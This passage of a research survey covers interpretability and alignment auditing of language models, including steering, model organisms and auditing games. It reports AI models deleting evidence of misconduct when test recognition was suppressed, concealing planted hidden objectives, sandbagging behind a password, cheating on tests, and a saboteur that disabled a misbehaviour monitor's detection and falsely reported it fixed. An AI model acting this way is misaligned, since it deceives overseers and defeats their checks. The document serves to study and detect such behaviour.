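When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", Haiku's response moved away from 0.8. When they varied the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working on the cosine problem always led to that answer. On the square-root problem, its working sometimes included second-guessing, but it always computed 8 and reached the correct answer.

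The cosine problem also exposes a weakness in tests that alter the written reasoning. If a tester changed the written 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku might well answer 3, and the tester would correctly conclude that the step had caused the answer. But the test would miss that the user's suggested answer had caused the step. To detect that, the tester would need to use a graph or change the user's suggestion.

The researchers chose these three examples and had a clear guess about what they would find in each. They couldn't explain why Haiku attended to the user's answer, because their graphs don't cover attention. The cases show that researchers can sometimes use white-box methods to distinguish real working from invented working, but not how often Haiku produces each.

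### Editing what a description says

An investigator can also test a translated reading by rewriting it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an NLA's reconstructor the original description and an edited one, and used the difference between the two rebuilt activations, Δ, as a steering direction:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes α the strength of the change relative to the activation.

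They first tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 and the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit. In the description from the end of the first line, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and they steered only at that token. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

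They also tried replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the planning. The reading of Opus 4.6 may therefore have been right about the plan but taken at the wrong layer, or the plan may have been spread over several tokens.

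In the second experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even answers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The descriptions indicated that the model represented even numbers as rewarded. The researchers edited the descriptions to replace reward with penalty, so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized", and used the edit to steer the model at a single token at the end of the formula. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than when they steered in a random direction. Every answer was still a number.

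This is stronger evidence than the rhyme. The edited description of the couplet contained the word "mouse", so the steering might have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. The second edit didn't supply the answer, so for "penalty" to produce odd numbers, the change had to pass through a later step in which the model chose what to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief that influenced the choice.

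Steering may instead have made the model ignore the formula and follow the user's request for an odd number. Asking for any number at all would distinguish these explanations. If steering still produced mostly odd answers, the model would appear to be avoiding even numbers and not just obeying the user. The original behaviour also varied with the size of the reward and small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

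### Suppressing the recognition of a test

In safety tests before its release in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well but often remarked that it was being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how Anthropic researchers used steering to suppress the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and see whether it would still behave well.

Some of the directions were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". They computed others from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for a statement that the assistant was talking with a user from the activations for a statement that it was being tested. They then steered the model away from each direction in 100 scenarios that gave it an opportunity to misbehave.

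Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios. Suppressing each direction reduced how often it mentioned a test. Suppressing some of them also led to misbehaviour, mostly in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. Ten random features produced no misbehaviour.

In one scenario, the model learned that a compliance scan would soon reveal its misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence during system maintenance without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete the files, but it deleted them when the internal direction for testing was suppressed. Its normal refusal hadn't mentioned a test, so unspoken recognition that it was being tested may have contributed to the refusal.

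By the earlier rule, no failures in 100 trials of these scenarios still suggests that the unsteered model fails on fewer than about 3% of similar prompts. But if the model behaved well partly because it recognised the scenarios as tests, that bound doesn't extend to situations it takes to be real, which matter most.

The 8% also does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers tuned the steering strength to get the largest effect they could without obviously damaging the model, and 8% was the highest of several results. The steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when models misbehave naturally, so steering may have impaired its judgement. The comparison with random features partly addresses this objection, because they matched the strength of the chosen features, but the researchers had not scaled the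 directions built from pairs of prompts to that strength.

Other results suggest that the effect is real but limited. On scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, and on scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 sometimes misbehaved without any steering. Among its responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activity weakly predicted whether it would behave well. This evidence is useful because it comes from the model's natural behaviour. Anthropic also notes that even under the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios. The company concludes that the good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but adds that this needn't involve strategic deception, since recognising a test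 might simply remind the model of its principles.

### States the model never enters

An intervention can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common methods often do this. Such a state may be harmless, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses.

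In the toy network, suppose the investigator patches along a direction that combines the first and second hidden values equally. Patching from the run on 5 into the run on 1 adds 2 to each of them, which changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so she seems to have found where the network carries x. But the second value is 0 in every ordinary run, and the first has no effect on the output. The patch used the difference in the first value between the two runs to change the second, which does affect the output, and so created a route that the network does not ordinarily use.

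Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they looked for it in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary". They patched in activations from sentences with the first two names in the opposite order, aiming to make the model answer "John". To measure success, they compared D, the model's preference for the right name, before and after patching:

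shift = 1 − D after patching / D before patching

A shift of 0% means no change on average, and a shift above 100% means that, on average, the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one. The researchers used DAS to find one direction among the neurons of a layer that earlier research had judged unimportant for the task, and another in the model's main stream of activations, which passes information between layers. They also repeated each patch with part of the direction removed. For the neurons, this was the part that the layer's output weights ignore, and for the main stream, it was a comparable part.

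| What they patched | Shift | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the layer's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the main stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction among the neurons had a substantial effect, even though patching all of the neurons didn't. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that should have done nothing. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when the corresponding part was removed, and other experiments also suggested that GPT-2 uses this direction.

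Wu and colleagues dispute this interpretation. They show that removing the ignored part can make an obviously correct direction fail the test. In the toy network, patching the third value from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5. With the ignored part removed, the output is only 1.8, so the test would classify the route the network actually uses as an illusion. They also regard a 4.2% success rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this last point, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a consistent shift matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

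The third-value example is a good reason not to rely on this removal test alone. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that the so-called illusions are just facts about how networks represent things. That may be reasonable when studying what a network could do. But checking a model's account of an answer requires knowing what happened in the ordinary run, and a route that was inactive in that run can't have produced the answer.

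Liu and Chen tested how well researchers can recognise such cases. They planted hidden routes in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers could switch them off and see exactly which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", an altered activation's distance from natural ones was a poor warning sign. The standard nearest-neighbour measure of that distance was worse than guessing at identifying the interventions that used a planted route, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46. If anything, those interventions left the activation closer to natural ones.

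Their own test forces each neuron later in the model back into the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This worked well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the hidden route pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

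The danger is greatest when researchers search for an intervention that succeeds. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted routes when those routes pushed neurons out of range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. The rate was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers barred the search from the directions most likely to be genuine. These figures exclude hidden routes that keep every neuron in range, which the researchers' test often misses. The same uncertainty applies to the steering experiments on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, because a random direction is unlikely to activate a hidden route that responds to the chosen one.

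### Backups and shared causes

Interventions can also miss a real cause. Makelov and colleagues cite research that found backup components in language models, which are normally inactive but take over when a researcher removes another component. Suppose an investigator ablates the part of a model that computes the third side of the triangle, and the model still answers 30. She might conclude that the part was irrelevant, when a backup had taken over. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a reading doesn't matter.

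If changing an internal state changes the answer, that state contributed to the output, but other causes may have contributed more. In the Dallas example, the graph included a direct connection from Dallas to Austin as well as the route through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found a more troublesome case in a model trained to exploit the supposed biases of the automated judges that score models during training, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. When asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate", but it answered "vegetables" when the researchers suppressed the features for the judges' biases.

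The model suggested chocolate mostly out of habit, although its hidden goal of pleasing the judges made the difference. In the graph, the route from the features linked to that goal was weak. Stronger routes ran from ordinary cooking features, probably because training had rewarded the model directly for adding chocolate to recipes. If the model had said that it tends to put chocolate in everything, its explanation would have been true but incomplete.

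## Why no single reading is the whole truth about a model

A researcher's explanation of a model can be true but incomplete, just as the chocolate-recommending model's own explanation would have been. Better tools will close some of the gaps, but a researcher who could record and change every number in a model would still have to decide which details to leave out, which explanation to prefer when several fit, and what to count as a belief. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that many authors have argued over the decades that unlimited access to a brain would not by itself explain thought. Researchers who study neural networks already have almost that kind of access to the networks.

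### What each reading leaves out

Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network that compares two pairs of inputs. Two of its neurons deal with the first pair, x₁ and x₂:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

For the inputs 7 and 4, the two neurons hold 3 and 0. For 4 and 7 they hold 0 and 3, and for 5 and 5 they both hold 0. Their values are equal only when the inputs are equal, so it is correct to say that the neurons represent whether the inputs are the same. But this description leaves out which input is larger and by how much. The next layer adds the two values, so it receives the size of the difference.

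Every reading loses some information in this way. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one score. The part of an activation that an NLA misses could matter more than its size suggests, because a small component can determine the model's answer. A complete list of activations would lose nothing, but nobody could understand it. Losing information is therefore a fault only when the missing part is relevant to the question, as when an investigator uses a probe for falsehood to look for a misleading omission.

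### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checks whether researchers' tests pick out one correct summary, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

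The researchers first looked for circuits. They deleted part of the network, ran the rest on its own, and called what remained a perfect circuit if it still got every answer right. They found 85 perfect circuits. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "at least one input is 1" or "both inputs are 1". On average, 536 different sets of labels were consistent with a circuit's activity.

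Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. If a researcher sets the threshold for "on" between 0 and 1, a neuron means "at least one". If she sets it between 1 and 2, the same neuron means "both". XOR is "at least one, but not both", so she could label the first neuron "at least one" and the second "both", or the reverse. Both labelings give the right output for every input.

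Interventions didn't settle which algorithm the network used. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's variables, testing each candidate with interchange interventions. In these tests, both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

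These counts may overstate the problem for real models. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, too few to rule out many explanations, and training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. A circuit also passes if it can perform the task alone, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which researchers would have to justify leaving out the other parts. But they also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

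Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same model depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could likewise use any explanation that works. But that isn't enough to check what a model says about itself. Suppose a model adds two numbers and says "I carried the 1." If an explanation with carrying and an explanation without it both pass every test, the tests can't show whether the model's statement is true.

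### When any algorithm fits

The problem becomes extreme if researchers can match an algorithm to a network in any way they like. Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's variables only by rotating the activations, which is a linear operation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow any reversible transformation φ. They transform the activations from two runs, swap the part that is supposed to hold the variable, reverse the transformation, and let the network finish:

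h_new = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h), φ(h′)))

Here h comes from the run they are changing and h′ from the other run. They prove that, for any algorithm that solves a task, some transformation makes the network pass every such test, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so the network never loses information about its input.
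- At every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The transformation can succeed by acting as a lookup table. Because every input has its own activation, the transformation can identify the input and assign it the values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, it can select an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The transformation is then carrying out the algorithm, which needn't describe anything the network does by itself.

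Sutter and colleagues also trained such transformations on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sentences like those about Mary, John and the milk. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn this task after about 3,000 training steps. But with a sufficiently complex transformation, the algorithm scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, when the model's weights were random. A random model has no method for solving the task, so the transformation must have learned to solve it. Scores from linear transformations followed the model's real ability more closely. The complex transformations also failed on test sentences with names they had not been trained on.

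Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and are willing to say that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can say whether the pairs are alike in that both match or both differ. If she does this by judging whether each pair matches and then comparing the two judgements, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces. An explanation tailored to the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect that.

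This is the right standard for checking a model's account of itself, because in the minimal sense almost any network that adds correctly could be said to carry digits. Geiger and colleagues also remark that the necessary transformations were strikingly hard to learn, but in the main experiments on a small network this was true for only one of the three algorithms. Failure on new inputs is a more dependable warning than difficulty in learning the transformations.

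Researchers could instead allow only linear transformations, but whether these work depends on the concepts the researchers choose. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) give the example of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Early researchers used non-linear probes to test whether the model represented each square as black or white. Later researchers found that a linear probe was enough when they labeled each square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A researcher who used only linear probes and the black and white labels might have concluded that the model did not clearly represent the board.

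### Right at one level, silent at another

Two explanations can also differ without competing. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study anything that processes information, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend them for neural networks. They use the example of a cash register:

- At the computational level, a description covers what the register does, which is add.
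- At the algorithmic level, it covers the method, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying.
- At the implementation level, it covers the parts that do the work, such as gears or silicon circuits.

Haiku's "I carried the 1" is a claim about its algorithm. Its correct answers are evidence at the computational level, and a list of its active neurons would be evidence at the implementation level, so neither alone could settle the claim.

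He and colleagues apply the same levels to deception. A computational account would cover what a model gains by deceiving and what determines whether it lies. An algorithmic account would cover how it represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how it combines them. An implementation account would identify the layers and attention heads involved. Even a probe that perfectly separates honest from deceptive replies doesn't show what purpose a lie served. He and colleagues think interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level.

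The levels constrain one another. For example, a model that can add numbers of any length can't be relying only on memorised two-digit sums. Two explanations at the same level can still contradict each other, as many did for the XOR network.

### Whether an internal pattern is a belief

Friedman and Duede argue that an internal state could meet requirements like Herrmann and Levinstein's, such as accuracy and coherence, without being a belief, because the model might only accept the content. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and this will guide what she says and keep it consistent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across situations, while what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. The lawyer may therefore treat her client as innocent in court but not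 when her own property is at risk.

A model that has been told it is in a simulation might represent its targets as simulated because it believes they are, or because it has adopted that as a working assumption. A probe could easily give the same score in both cases. An investigator could try to distinguish them by giving the model evidence that the targets are real, or by making the consequences of a mistake more serious, and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

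The philosopher Donald Davidson had a more general reason for thinking that one observation can't establish a belief. If a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", she may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, or she may use the word differently. An interpreter has to work out what she means and what she believes together, from her remarks in many situations, while assuming that she is mostly right. Labels on activations raise the same difficulty. A direction labelled "simulated" might stand for "not real", "fictional" or "described to me as simulated", and only some situations would reveal which.

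Friedman and Duede cite work that found two truth-related directions in language models. One separates true statements from false ones in general, and the other also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could learn a mix of the two, which may explain why early probes failed on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

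A model may also have no single settled belief to find. On some theories, people's beliefs are fragmented, and different contexts bring out different ones. For example, someone may know that a street has become one-way and still plan a route the wrong way down it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives a reason to expect something similar in language models, which run many mechanisms in parallel, from crude word associations to general principles. Suppose one mechanism detects signs that a target is real while another keeps applying the instruction that everything is simulated, and each controls some of the model's actions. There may then be no answer to which one represents what the model really believes.

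Daniel Dennett's essay *Real Patterns* (1991) treats beliefs as patterns in behaviour, which are real because attributing them lets an observer predict what someone will do without tracking every detail. Similarly, a striped pattern is still there if a tenth of its dots are the wrong colour, because "stripes, with these exceptions" is a shorter description than a list of every dot. On this view, two observers might attribute slightly different beliefs, each with its own exceptions, and there need be no further fact that makes one of them right.

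Behaviour alone has limits too. Beckmann and Queloz mention Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its replies in an enormous table. The replies could be as good as a person's, and only someone who looked inside would discover the table. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may also behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them. Their argument against inferring a belief from a probe alone is convincing, but it is no reason to discard the probe. An investigator can vary the evidence and the stakes while recording activations, and check whether the internal state and the behaviour change together.

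### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Researchers can still judge explanations by evidence rather than taste. When they suppressed Haiku's Texas features and activated its California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", and that result holds whichever explanation someone prefers. Explanations that fit the same data can also lead to different predictions about new inputs, which researchers can test to choose between them.

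*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used known mechanisms to predict when a model would make mistakes. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to say whether a price fell between two limits. Earlier research had identified the algorithm models use for this and the activations that hold its intermediate results. To predict whether the model would get a new question right, the researchers patched those activations from the new question into questions it had already answered correctly. If the answers changed as the algorithm required, the model was probably using the same algorithm on the new question, so they predicted a correct answer.

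They then changed the currency from dollars to lira, which shouldn't affect the method. The AUROC of their predictions fell from 0.907 to 0.856. An ordinary probe for correct answers, which had done better on the familiar questions, fell from 0.955 to 0.627. Predictions based on the mechanism were the best on eight of ten tests with altered inputs. But making these predictions requires an algorithm that somebody has already proposed, and the version they used assumes that the model stores the algorithm's variables linearly. It also predicts whether an answer will be correct, not whether the model's account of that answer is true.

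An explanation can predict a model's behavior well and still be wrong about its causes. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. To find out which rule each model had learned, the researchers tested it on strings such as )(, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but aren't properly nested.

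On ordinary strings, some models had attention heads that tracked where the nesting broke down. These models usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings, as Li and colleagues had predicted. But when the researchers removed the heads, they found that some had been suppressing the rule. They accept this result because they are looking for signs that predict a model's behavior, whether or not those signs cause it. An investigator who had cited the suppressing heads as the reason a model followed the rule would have been wrong.

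A few of the models classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this shortcut on ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones and the models were at least 99% accurate. An explanation could therefore have fitted everything these models did on ordinary strings and still have failed to predict how they classified the new ones.

Attention patterns aren't always reliable. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes a transformer, also trained on bracket strings, whose interpretable attention patterns were all misleading, because a model can do the task by routes that bypass attention. Li and colleagues also relied on a correlation across hundreds of similar models, while an investigator usually has just one.

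Prediction is harder still for larger models and more difficult problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a contest to predict, using a model's internals, whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In trials on an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model, a simple probe was right about 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's internal confidence about 69%, where guessing would give 50%. The organisers offer these methods as starting points for contestants to improve on.

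Successful predictions make one reading better than another, but only for the inputs and level of detail they cover. The routes traced in Haiku support the claim that it used an estimate of size to get the tens digit of 36 + 59. If they also predicted which unfamiliar sums Haiku gets wrong, they would support a broader claim about how it adds. Neither result would show what Haiku believed about its method when it wrote that it had carried the 1. To find that out, an investigator would also have to see how Haiku describes its method in other situations, and whether it changes the description when given evidence that the description is wrong.

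## Checking the methods on models whose answers are known

Before an investigator relies on a method to tell whether an unfamiliar model has a trait, she needs to know how often the method flags models that have the trait (its hit rate) and how often it flags models that don't (its false-alarm rate). She needs both rates because a method that flags every model has a perfect hit rate but is useless. She has to measure them on models already known to have or lack the trait, since she doesn't know whether the model she is investigating has it.

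### Planting a trait

Model organisms provide such cases. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden traits. One trait is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

The researchers planted every trait in two ways. For half of the organisms, they had another model act out the trait in 3,000 conversations, then trained Llama on these along with 3,000 ordinary conversations so that it would behave normally most of the time. For the other half, they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the trait. Training on these documents was enough to make the model behave as they described.

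Many of these models readily admitted the trait. Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 51% of test prompts for the models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations. A model that confesses is too easy to audit, so they trained the organisms to stop. An automated attacker extracted confessions, another model rewrote the replies to remove the admission, and the researchers trained the organisms on the rewritten replies. A stricter version of this training, which also penalised the original confessions, brought the rates down to about 2% and 1%. To check that the traits had survived, the researchers tested each organism in 50 scenarios designed to elicit its trait. All 56 organisms showed their trait more than the original Llama did.

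### Finding a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a trait in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues proposed such games as a way to test audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model had the same hidden objective as the model that recommended chocolate for soup, which was to please reward models, the automated judges used in training.

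Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of this organism trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training began with documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were not, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. The model was not trained to act on the other five. If it acted on those too, it would be applying information from the documents, not just repeating behaviour it had been trained to produce.

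Three of the four human teams that played the original game found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the Oxford documents. The success rate is also a very rough estimate, because it comes from four attempts on one model. The teams can't improve it by playing again, because they now know the answer.

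Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how to get around this by replacing the human auditors with AI agents that start afresh each time. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

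### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an agent could win by reading an NLA's descriptions of the organism's activations instead of its training data. Earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the organism's training data, but failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search those documents. To avoid this, the researchers trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that contained none of the Oxford documents.

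The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the original game. It could always talk to the organism, and in different runs it could also use the NLA, the sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, the auditor had to establish in its final report that the organism knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon, and a list of odd habits was not enough. The researchers also changed the marking rules from Anthropic's earlier work, which had given too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change seems reasonable, but the new win rates aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

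Agents with the NLA could win without any training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it and applied the NLA across the response. Some of the NLA's descriptions called the behaviour an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

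The NLA helped agents explain the habits, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. The NLA also made no difference when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

Success also depended on the layer. The NLA read activations just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth Anthropic chose for its other Claude NLAs, mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who used that depth would have learned about the chocolate but not the reason for it. The researchers knew where to look because of the earlier work. An auditor of a new model wouldn't have that help, so the win rates probably overstate how well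 an NLA would do there.

The NLA's mention of the study may also have come from its verbalizer's own knowledge rather than from the organism's activation. The verbalizer began as a copy of the organism, so it started with the same knowledge of the Oxford study. Given an activation about chocolate, it could have described the study even if the organism was not representing it at that moment. The layer results count against this explanation, because a verbalizer at the later layer presumably had the same knowledge and did not mention reward models. The distinction may not matter to an auditor looking for the cause of a model's habits, but it does matter to anyone who wants to say what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe.

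### Which tools help an auditor

A method that works on one organism may fail on others. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 one extra tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each of their 56 organisms. After each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden trait and succeeded if any was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
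| Plain text for the organism to continue, from prompts written by another model | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the organism, from prompts written by another model | 53.2% |
| Transcripts from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the organism towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools were black-box tools that took the organism out of its role as an assistant, where it had learned to hide its trait. For example, when the organism that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write a user's message, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent investigated this clue and identified the trait in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on organisms with the milder training against confession.

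White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest organisms, which had learned their traits from documents and had the milder training. The tools raised the average success rate on these from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on organisms with the stricter training. Some individual gains were large. The agent discovered one organism's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle.

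An agent can also have the right evidence and miss its meaning. One organism cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Steering organisms towards honesty hurt the investigation, because they often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent pursued.

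These success rates therefore depend on both the tools and the agent using them, and a more capable agent might do better with the same tools. The scoring was also generous, since an agent could make nine false accusations and still succeed. The 58% therefore does not measure how often agents make false accusations.

### Adding innocent models

An auditing game needs some models with nothing to find to measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included such models. One team trained some models to sandbag, or hide an ability during a test, by doing badly unless the prompt contained a password. It gave other models harmless oddities that might look suspicious, such as a tendency to use double negatives.

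The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the innocent ones. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also flagged harmless oddities, and the auditors struggled to decide how far to trust the scores. The same probes would have looked much better in a game without innocent models.

Anthropic's auditors had more success with an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They made three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had inside knowledge of the company. They instructed the model to sabotage Anthropic's work, removed the instruction and the model's private planning from the transcripts, and trained on what was left. They also trained one saboteur on documents in which Claude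 turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. They did not train any of the three to evade an audit. The test also included two benign models.

An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which of the five models were saboteurs had two hours to judge them. The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company and less than 50% confidence that each benign model was. Some of the evidence was blatant. One model had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI systems for misbehaviour. It made the program's detection functions return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the service.

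The automated agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid it, because the benign models also misbehaved in scattered ways. The researcher found this evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

A perfect result on five models is weak evidence of how often a method catches saboteurs or wrongly flags innocent models. A method that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would catch all three about one time in twenty, and a method that wrongly flagged 78% of innocent models would clear both innocent ones about as often. Treutlein and colleagues also warn that models whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to detect, and that a model might avoid detection by behaving well whenever it recognised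 an audit.

### When nobody knows the answer

Researchers can't easily check in this way whether a model recognises an audit, because they can't plant a suspicion and be sure the model holds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed things that ought to make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less likely to think it was being tested, and checked whether the NLA's readings changed in the same direction.

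For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's response and generated a description of the activation at each one. Another model then judged whether each description showed awareness of a test, and the transcript counted as aware if at least one did. This grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they checked by hand. This shows that the grader could recognise descriptions that referred to a test, but not that the descriptions were true.

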